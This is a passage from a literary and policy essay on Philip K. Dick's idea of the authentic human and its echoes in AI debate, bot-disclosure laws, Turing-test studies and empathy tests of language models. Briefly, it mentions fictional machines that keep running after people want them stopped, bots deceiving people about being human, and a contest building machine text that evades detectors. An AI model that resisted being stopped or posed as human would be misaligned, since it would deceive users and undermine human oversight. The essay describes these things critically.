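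Dick's phone freaks were hobbyists who had worked out how to make free calls. According to a *Los Angeles Times* article that he quotes, they had found 22 ways to do it without credit cards. One of them, known as Captain Crunch, discovered that a whistle from a box of breakfast cereal sounded at 2,600 cycles per second, the frequency that marked a telephone line as idle. The network had the same weakness as the pigeon, because it responded to the toy as if it were the network's own signal. With a home-made box of switches in a phone booth, he reached a professor of classical Greek in Florence in less than a minute. Dick contrasts this with an AT&T engineer's dream of giving every baby a telephone number for life, with a pocket-sized screen that would stay blank if the friend being called had died. He is delighted that neither science fiction writers nor the telephone company had foreseen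 the phone freaks.

He closes with the story of a girl he knew who was driving behind a truck loaded with Coca-Cola. When it parked, she filled her car with as many cases as would fit. She and her friends drank the Coke for weeks, and then she returned the empty bottles to a shop for the deposits. Dick grants that this was "ethically questionable", but he calls it truly human and asks God to bless her.

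The theft is unpredictable, but it is kind only to her friends, and Dick gives no thought to the driver, who may have had to account for the missing cases. Lawrence Sutin, who edited *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), doubts that this praise of "random ripoffs" will convince readers who live with a lot of crime. Dick was less relaxed about theft in his own life. According to Cameron in *Mad Flight of a Manic Phoenix*, someone had ransacked Dick's house three months before he came to Vancouver. In the speech, Dick mentions that he usually locks his car to protect his shopping and owes $840 for a burglar alarm.

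Dick's best defence is that he admires the girl's defiance without claiming that she is good. He calls her bravery "spirited, although not spiritual". On this reading, the theft shows only that nobody controls her. That may be a sign of freedom, but it differs from the kindness that defined a human being in *Human Is*, and a person can easily have one without the other. Rachael Rosen, for example, surprised everybody when she pushed Deckard's goat off the roof, but the act was cruel.

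Reliable people are a harder problem for Dick, because a parent who gets up for a crying baby every night is predictable, and so is a monk who has freely chosen to live by a strict timetable. Ibrahim and Alizadeh Tabrizi quote N. Katherine Hayles's remark that the traits Dick treats as human are those "the liberal humanist subject is supposed to have", meaning the independent, self-governing individual. That may be why he says so little in favor of people who live well by a rule.

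Yet Dick knew that unreliable people can hurt others. In the same speech he describes an eighteen-year-old whose boyfriend promised to marry her after she had an abortion and then wanted nothing more to do with her. Dick visited her in hospital, took her in while she recovered, and is still furious with the boyfriend. He had also planned to bring a nineteen-year-old friend, Kathy, to Vancouver. In a letter quoted by Walsh (1972) in *Science-fiction...comes of age*, he said she embodied what he believed in. She tore up her plane ticket, which fit the unreliability the speech praised. Cameron quotes him as saying that it "almost killed" him that she had not heard a speech whose idea of the authentic person described her so clearly.

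The most sensible reply is that people should be unpredictable to those who want to use them and dependable to their friends. Dick never quite says this, but it fits his advice to "cheat, lie, evade, fake it" and forge documents under an all-powerful state. This reply also means that he can no longer condemn androids simply for deceiving people, but would have to ask whom they deceive and why.

### The machine that stops to help

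Dick (1975) makes kindness central again in *Man, Android and Machine*, an essay published in 1976 in the British anthology *Science fiction at large*. He now says that an android's origin does not matter and that readers should look for "a difference of behavior", not of essence. Pris in *We Can Build You* had a human mother but still counts as an android because she lacks warmth. By contrast, the taxicabs in his stories are purely mechanical but show kindness. For Dick, "human being" is a term for "a way of being in the world". He expects that millions of beings will one day be part living and part mechanical, and thinks that arguing over whether they are men or machines will be a word game.

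Dick's main example is a machine that stops its usual work to help someone. The person it helps will gratefully credit it with a humanity that no study of its relays could find. A scientist who traced the wiring to locate that humanity would repeat the mistake of those who searched the body for the soul. If he is right, the bounty hunters in his 1968 novel were also wrong to look for humanity on the dials of the Voigt-Kampff test.

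The helpful machine makes an exception for someone else's sake, so it meets both criteria, whereas the theft of the Coca-Cola met only one. It also shows how far Dick had moved since 1972, when he declared even the basest human schemes preferable to "the most exalted tropisms of machines", meaning their built-in responses. In Vancouver he had discussed a Ray Bradbury story about an empty police car that follows a man, and said that he would have put a teenage car thief at the wheel. Three years later he would presumably have accepted an empty car that stopped to help.

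But machines can also help people routinely. Lift doors reopen when somebody is standing between them, and people don't credit them with humanity for it. Dick anticipates this by requiring that the machine pause "by reason of a decision". However, an onlooker cannot see a decision, and Dick had earlier denied that machines have intent. Either he had changed his mind, or the grateful person is mistaken. Requiring the helper to interrupt a routine is also too strict for human beings. A nurse who goes to a patient in pain is following her routine, but she may still be kind.

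Dick is more convincing about what an android fails to do. In his novel *Ubik* (1969), Joe Chip drags himself up a staircase as his strength drains away. Dick says he fears the figure who watches and "offers no hand" more than he fears the killer. The description of the watcher fits the SS diarist well, since he heard starving children and worried about his sleep.

Later in the essay Dick suggests that human beings may be the true machines, gloves that God puts on to move things about. In his 1977 speech at Metz in France, mostly about alternate worlds, he called people "instruments" of a hidden God's work, according to Open Culture's *Hear Philip K. Dick's Famous Metz Speech*. Presumably he accepts God using people this way because he trusts God's purposes, but in 1972 he had said that a good purpose did not excuse using people.

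### Masks

For years, Dick writes, his theme had been that the devil has a metal face. Now he thinks he mistook a mask for a face. He imagines meeting the Athenian leader Pericles in the fog and mistaking his pitiless metal war mask for the man himself. A frightening mask usually covers something soft, he reasons, just as a harmless moth has markings like eyes to scare off predators. By the same reasoning, killers can look gentle, so he concludes that "in neither case can we go on surface appearance".

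This threatens his own criterion, because behaviour can itself be a mask. Tasso hid her intentions behind coffee and conversation, and anyone who judged her by what she did that evening would have called her kind. Dick could answer that one evening is too short a test, because a smile or a handshake is easy to fake, while repeatedly making sacrifices to help someone is much harder. Tasso gave herself away as soon as there was only one seat in the rocket.

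That answer deals with deceivers who eventually get what they want. A more patient deceiver might spend a lifetime doing good while waiting for an opportunity that never came. If behaviour alone made someone human, this deceiver would be human. Dick could hardly agree, since he says that "we must penetrate to the heart of each". For him, behaviour must be evidence of something else, most likely real concern for others. This is a reasonable view, but it means that no one can be certain another person is human, a conclusion he had already reached in *Second Variety*.

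### The people he calls schizoid

Dick's psychiatric vocabulary does more damage. In the 1972 speech he quotes a person he calls schizoid, who said he could "receive signals from others" but send none until an injection recharged him. Dick comments that "the soul is dead or never lived". He doesn't seem to consider that the speaker might have been describing exhaustion or asking for help. He also says psychiatric drugs damage the soul because they make patients stable and predictable, although he has just explained that patients recover on them. Someone whose moods have wrecked his life may well be freer once they are predictable.

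Dick is blunter in the 1975 essay, where he writes that a person without proper feeling "is the same as an android built so as to lack it". McInnis (2018), in *The Posthuman Vision of Philip K. Dick*, tries to soften this by arguing that Dick never says a schizoid person is an android, only that the two behave alike. But Dick introduces Pris as an example of the androids among us before he calls her schizoid, which counts against this reading. Dick's 1981 interview with Paul Sammon supports McInnis better, because there Dick described the android as a metaphor for people who are physically human but behave in a non-human way. Even as a metaphor, this is dangerous because it likens people to beings that the police shoot in his fiction.

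Other passages in his work are kinder. One of the psychiatrists who examined Dick as a boy thought he might have schizophrenia, and the idea frightened him all his life, according to Sutin. In a 1965 essay, Dick applies a version of the schizoid label to his own adolescence, when he would gaze at a girl for a year, imagining every possible outcome, and never speak to her. He had plenty of feeling but was too frightened to show it. In 1964 he had written that when someone hallucinates, the "breakdown of empathy is double", because that person and other people cannot enter into each other's worlds. He thought that the person's emotions almost certainly suited what the person perceived.

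These remarks apply more to fear and hallucination than to indifference, so they do not excuse what he says about cold people. He would have done better to apply his own account of masks here. If a moth can look terrifying and be harmless, a person with a flat voice and a blank face may be quite kind. He could then have used "android" only for what people do, such as standing by while someone suffers, without bringing in their diagnoses.

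### Fake realities and quiet refusals

Dick wrote the last of these essays, *How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later* (1978), as a speech but probably never delivered it. In it, he connects the authentic human being with his other main subject, the nature of reality. He says that governments, corporations and the media manufacture false worlds and deliver them electronically into people's heads. In television police dramas, for example, the police always win, which teaches viewers to be passive and cooperate. He concludes that "Fake realities will create fake humans", who then produce more fake realities and sell them to others.

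Dick does not show that believing something false makes a person false. The people underground in *The Defenders* believed in a war that had ended eight years before, and their fear and grief were as human as anyone's. His claim is more plausible if the danger is the habits a false world encourages, such as doing what one is told. But he also says that manufactured realities never reach the heart of true human beings, and that children watch television, understand it and reject what they need to. In that case a fake reality can only make a fake human of someone who was already inclined to go along with it.

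When Dick describes the authentic human being, he leaves out the teenage thieves. Such a person "instinctively knows what he should not do" and will balk at doing it, even if he and those he loves suffer for it. Dick admires ordinary people who say no to a tyrant and calmly take the consequences, and he finds their humanity less in great deeds than in "their quiet refusals". This is his best answer to the objection about reliable people. Anyone who knows them well can predict that they will refuse, and that predictability makes them useless to the tyrant.

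It also makes his treatment of the pigeon look very odd. The android Dick described in 1972 would starve before it rejected a perfectly good part, and he thought this proved it was a machine. The authentic human being he described in 1978 accepts terrible consequences rather than do what he knows is wrong. An observer on the factory floor could not tell them apart. The difference would have to be that the human being understands why the act is wrong and could have done it anyway, while the android is unable to do anything else.

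## What later debate about AI has taken from Dick

Writers on AI often mention Dick, but most only note a resemblance to his fiction. A commentator in UnHerd (2026), for instance, describes a woman whose job is to correct an AI's mistakes in product descriptions, and remarks that the job would suit a Dick character. Influence is easier to document when someone borrows a name or an argument. In 2005 the roboticist David Hanson and his collaborators built an android portrait of Dick, with a conversational program trained on his writings. They lost it on a flight that year, and Hanson's company helped make another in 2011.

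There is little evidence that AI safety researchers drew on Dick. Some of his plots look like early versions of their worries. The factories in *Autofac* keep following an order after people want them to stop, and Vulcan III works out what its keepers are hiding from it. But anyone thinking about powerful machines could arrive at these problems without reading him. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s. According to Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, they mean Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician behind the "Singularity", a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding.

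UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a profile of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, opens with the empathy test in *Blade Runner*. The comparison comes from the journalist, John Sanford, who had watched the film the night before they met, and not from Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel expects that within five to thirty years an AI system may say it is conscious. Millions of people will believe it and millions will not, and he thinks nobody will be in a position to say who is right. The officers in *Impostor* could not settle their question by listening to Olham either, but they wanted to know whether he was a robot, whereas everyone would already know that Schwitzgebel's AI system was a machine.

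### Fake people on the internet

In *Philip K. Dick and the Fake Humans*, which the *Boston Review* published in 2018, Farrell argues that the internet resembles Dick's world more than George Orwell's or Aldous Huxley's. Orwell and Huxley imagined systems of control that work. Technology companies also watch people closely, but their algorithms make mistakes, and it is increasingly hard for them to distinguish what people do freely from the effects of manipulation, including the companies' own.

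Farrell compares the result to an ecology in which deceptive programs live off large commercial systems. Scammers use algorithms to write fake books and sell them on Amazon. Two pricing bots once bid a biology book up to more than $23 million. A hack of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who want affairs, revealed that tens of thousands of the women on it were programs sending chatty messages to male customers.

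Farrell connects these cases to Dick's 1978 warning that fake realities produce fake humans. When he reprinted his own essay as *The PKD Dystopia* in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he thought its argument held perhaps even better than before. The essay relies on estimates that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts were probably fake and that bots produced about a fifth of the measurable political discussion around the 2016 American presidential election. Rumours spread by bots get mixed up with rumours about bots, and Farrell suspects that propaganda may do less harm by persuading people than by leaving them unsure whom to believe.

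Farrell says that people seem no better at detecting bots than Dick's characters are at detecting androids, because they are about as likely to retweet a bot as a person. But a retweet doesn't show that the bot fooled anyone, since people retweet messages they like, often without caring who wrote them.

The contrast with Orwell is also too sharp, since a government can frighten people without accurate information. Errors can make surveillance worse for people who are wrongly accused, such as the patients who might fail the Voigt-Kampff test and be killed as androids.

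In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large AI models as intelligent agents. They see the models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. On that view, "fake human" is a misleading name for a dating-site bot, because the bot had no intentions towards anyone. The company behind it wanted customers to keep paying. Farrell's social criticism still applies, since the customers were deceived about whom they were talking to, but here a human being is to blame, whereas in *Second Variety* nobody was directing the Davids any longer.

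In *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (*Financial Times*, 8 August 2026), Farrell and Dan Wang, who writes about technology and China, turn from bots to the people who own the technology. They observe that Silicon Valley likes to present its plans in the style of 1950s science fiction about humanity spreading to the stars. They think it delivers something closer to Dick's faulty gadgets and unstable tycoons. In *Ubik*, an apartment door demands payment to open and threatens to sue when the hero unscrews it. Dick's characters often imagine a sinister mastermind behind their troubles and then find somebody petty. In *Ubik* it is a disturbed adolescent who torments the dead, and Farrell and Wang are reminded of Donald Trump.

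Comparisons like these are easy to make, because Dick wrote more than forty novels full of tycoons, drugs and failing machines, and anyone looking for a modern billionaire's double will probably find one. The essay is more useful when it draws lessons that a reader could dispute. One is that political leaders worry too much about ordinary geopolitics and too little about technologies that could take over people's sense of reality. Another is that people should decide what technology is for from the bottom up, starting with those around them.

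Farrell and Wang also hold that technology "can still be an ally for human ends", a useful reminder for readers who remember only Dick's killer machines. Their evidence is mixed. They cite *Vulcan's Hammer*, where one computer works with humans against its successor, though its own survival was also at stake. They add that Dick's aliens, which they take to be technology in disguise, tend to be friendly. Yet in 2018 Farrell had listed aliens who impersonate people in two stories and an invading alien intelligence in *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*. The Lincoln in *We Can Build You* and the machine in Dick's 1975 essay that stops its work to help someone would have been better examples.

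### "Blade Runner" laws

In a *New York Times* article of July 2017, the law professor Tim Wu proposed a "Blade Runner" law that would make it illegal to deploy a program that poses as a human. In the film, the police have to find the replicants, whereas Wu's law would require whoever deployed a program to make sure it identified itself. This comes close to Dick's remark that he would trust a robot and not an android, but the law's name alone does not show that Wu had that remark in mind.

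California passed a narrower law in 2018, effective July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be a lonely stranger without trying to do either. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the section, even if the bot lies about the product, although other consumer laws may still apply.

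In 2025 the state assembly voted 77 to 2 for a bill to amend this law, but a senate committee has held it since 29 August that year, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill defines a bot partly as an automated account that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). That would have added something like Turing's test to the law, since a program that could fool nobody would not have counted as a bot.

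California has since passed a stricter law on customer service chatbots. Signed on 28 September 2026, it forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to represent such a chatbot as human. They must disclose what it is whenever it is likely to mislead a reasonable person, and a prosecutor does not have to show intent to deceive. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law also requires them to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks for a person with one within fifteen minutes, or to make an appointment within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, so this one was probably not yet in force in early December 2026.

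The European Union goes further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must do so no later than the first interaction, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on content that their systems generate, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026).

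The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that people must be told when they are exposed to a system that recognises emotions. This would include an AI system that read blushes and eye movements, as Deckard's Voigt-Kampff test does, although the EU's AI Act makes an exception for some police work.

Critics of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, often invoke Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), usually through Steven Spielberg's 2002 film. In the story, the police arrest people for murders that three clairvoyants have foreseen. The head of the unit reads that he will kill a man he has never met, and knowing the prediction affects what he does. The comparison is a strong protest against punishing people for things they have not done, but it fits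 the software less well, because forecasting programs work from crime records that they can also distort. Officers record more crime where the program sends them, which appears to confirm the forecast. The AI Act bans predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that an individual will offend, though the ban does not rely on Dick's work.

In the novel, the suspect has to submit to the test, and a wrong result may be fatal. Disclosure laws instead place the duty on the company or person running the machine, but Lamo and Calo (2019) show in *Regulating Bot Speech* how enforcement can return the burden to the suspect. They imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician, who suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. If a person is behind the account, that person has to come forward and prove it. There was no official way to prove that one is human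 without revealing one's identity, so even a false accusation could end someone's anonymity.

Lamo and Calo suggest that platforms or a trusted third party could certify that an account belongs to a human without publishing a name, and that the law could penalise people who make false accusations to silence someone. These precautions are sensible, but they matter less for a rule such as California's new one, because a prosecutor can examine a company's chatbot without unmasking a private critic. In 2019 an accused person could also prove they were human by holding a conversation, but Lamo and Calo warned that this would stop working as bots improved.

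### Detecting machines by their words

By 2025, people could no longer reliably tell a machine from a human in short written exchanges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then decide which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist, 23 percent of the time. To pass as human, GPT-4.5 needed a mask in the sense of Dick's 1975 essay, and it could adopt one when instructed.

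Since 2024 PAN, a series of public text-analysis contests, has run a task named after Dick's test, "Voight-Kampff" in the film's spelling. Programs try to tell human writing from machine writing. In the first year they had to pick the human text from a pair. The following year they had to judge each text on its own, which is harder and closer to what a teacher or editor faces. A partner contest invites other teams to generate text that the detectors will miss, much as the Rosen Association keeps improving its androids while the police look for a better test.

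Text detectors have little in common with Deckard's test, because they have only the words to go on, and he disregarded those. They also allow no follow-up question, and without one Deckard would have let Rachael go. They rely on habits of style, which a person can share and a machine can be told to avoid. Even a perfect detector would establish only who or what wrote a passage, while Dick's test was supposed to show whether the suspect cared about anything.

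### Measuring empathy in language models

Williams and Rosman (2025) come closer to that question in *Heartificial Intelligence*. Between June and November 2024, they gave eleven language models psychological tests designed for people. Three of the tests measure cognitive empathy and one measures affective empathy. Williams and Rosman don't claim to draw on Dick, but they separate the same two abilities that the SS man's diary led him to distinguish.

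The largest models did very well on tests of understanding other people. One test involves reading short stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion, and explaining why the characters behave as they do. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got the maximum of 4 on every kind of story. The best human group averaged 2.51, but they were eight-year-olds, and none of the comparison groups were adults. A second test involves predicting what someone in a given situation will feel. GPT-4o scored 0.80 out of 1 on this test, against 0.71 for psychology students in Sydney, who are a much fairer comparison group.

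The third test uses pictures of eyes. GPT-4o averaged 0.83 and Italian master's students 0.67, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude scored 0.40, and Gemini recognised happiness 6 percent of the time. The claim that language models beat humans at cognitive empathy therefore holds for written situations and for some models, but the evidence from faces is much less consistent.

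Williams and Rosman tested affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they feel or behave in certain ways. They told the models to answer as if assessing their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12, while five other models, including Copilot, scored zero. Psychology undergraduates averaged between 44 and 45, and a group of adolescents with behavioural problems averaged 40.5.

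Those zeros are suspicious. Half of the questionnaire's sixteen statements describe indifference to other people and are usually scored in reverse, so answering "never" to everything gives 32 out of 64. To score zero, a model would have to say that it never cares about others and is always indifferent to them. More probably, the models declined to claim any feelings or denied having them, and the scoring wrongly counted this as a complete lack of empathy.

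Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a doubtful measure of shared feeling even in people. It is less reliable still for a language model, because developers can train the model to deny or profess feelings, and its score will change accordingly. Dick's police looked for involuntary reactions such as blushing, but a chatbot has no face, and a questionnaire records only what it writes. Deckard could calibrate his instruments on human beings, whereas researchers who look at the activity inside a model could count a pattern there as evidence of feeling only if they already knew what feeling in a machine looks like.

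Williams and Rosman see an advantage in the combination they found, since a machine that understands feelings without sharing them could give steady support and never tire. Dick would have called a person with the same combination an android. Both judgements depend on what the understanding is used for, since a good counsellor and a swindler both need to know what frightens the person they are dealing with.

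In other studies, people rate how empathic a reply seems, which measures its effect on the reader. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies and varied the stated author. Across nine studies, readers found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

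The two results are compatible, because AI can write the kinder message and readers can still give it less credit once they know AI wrote it. They also complicate Dick's picture of a person who gratefully sees humanity in a helpful machine, since that gratitude depends partly on who the person thinks is helping. Article 50 may therefore make some chatbots less comforting. That would be a real loss for a lonely user, but a company that avoided it by keeping quiet about the AI would be relying on the deception that Dick disliked in androids.
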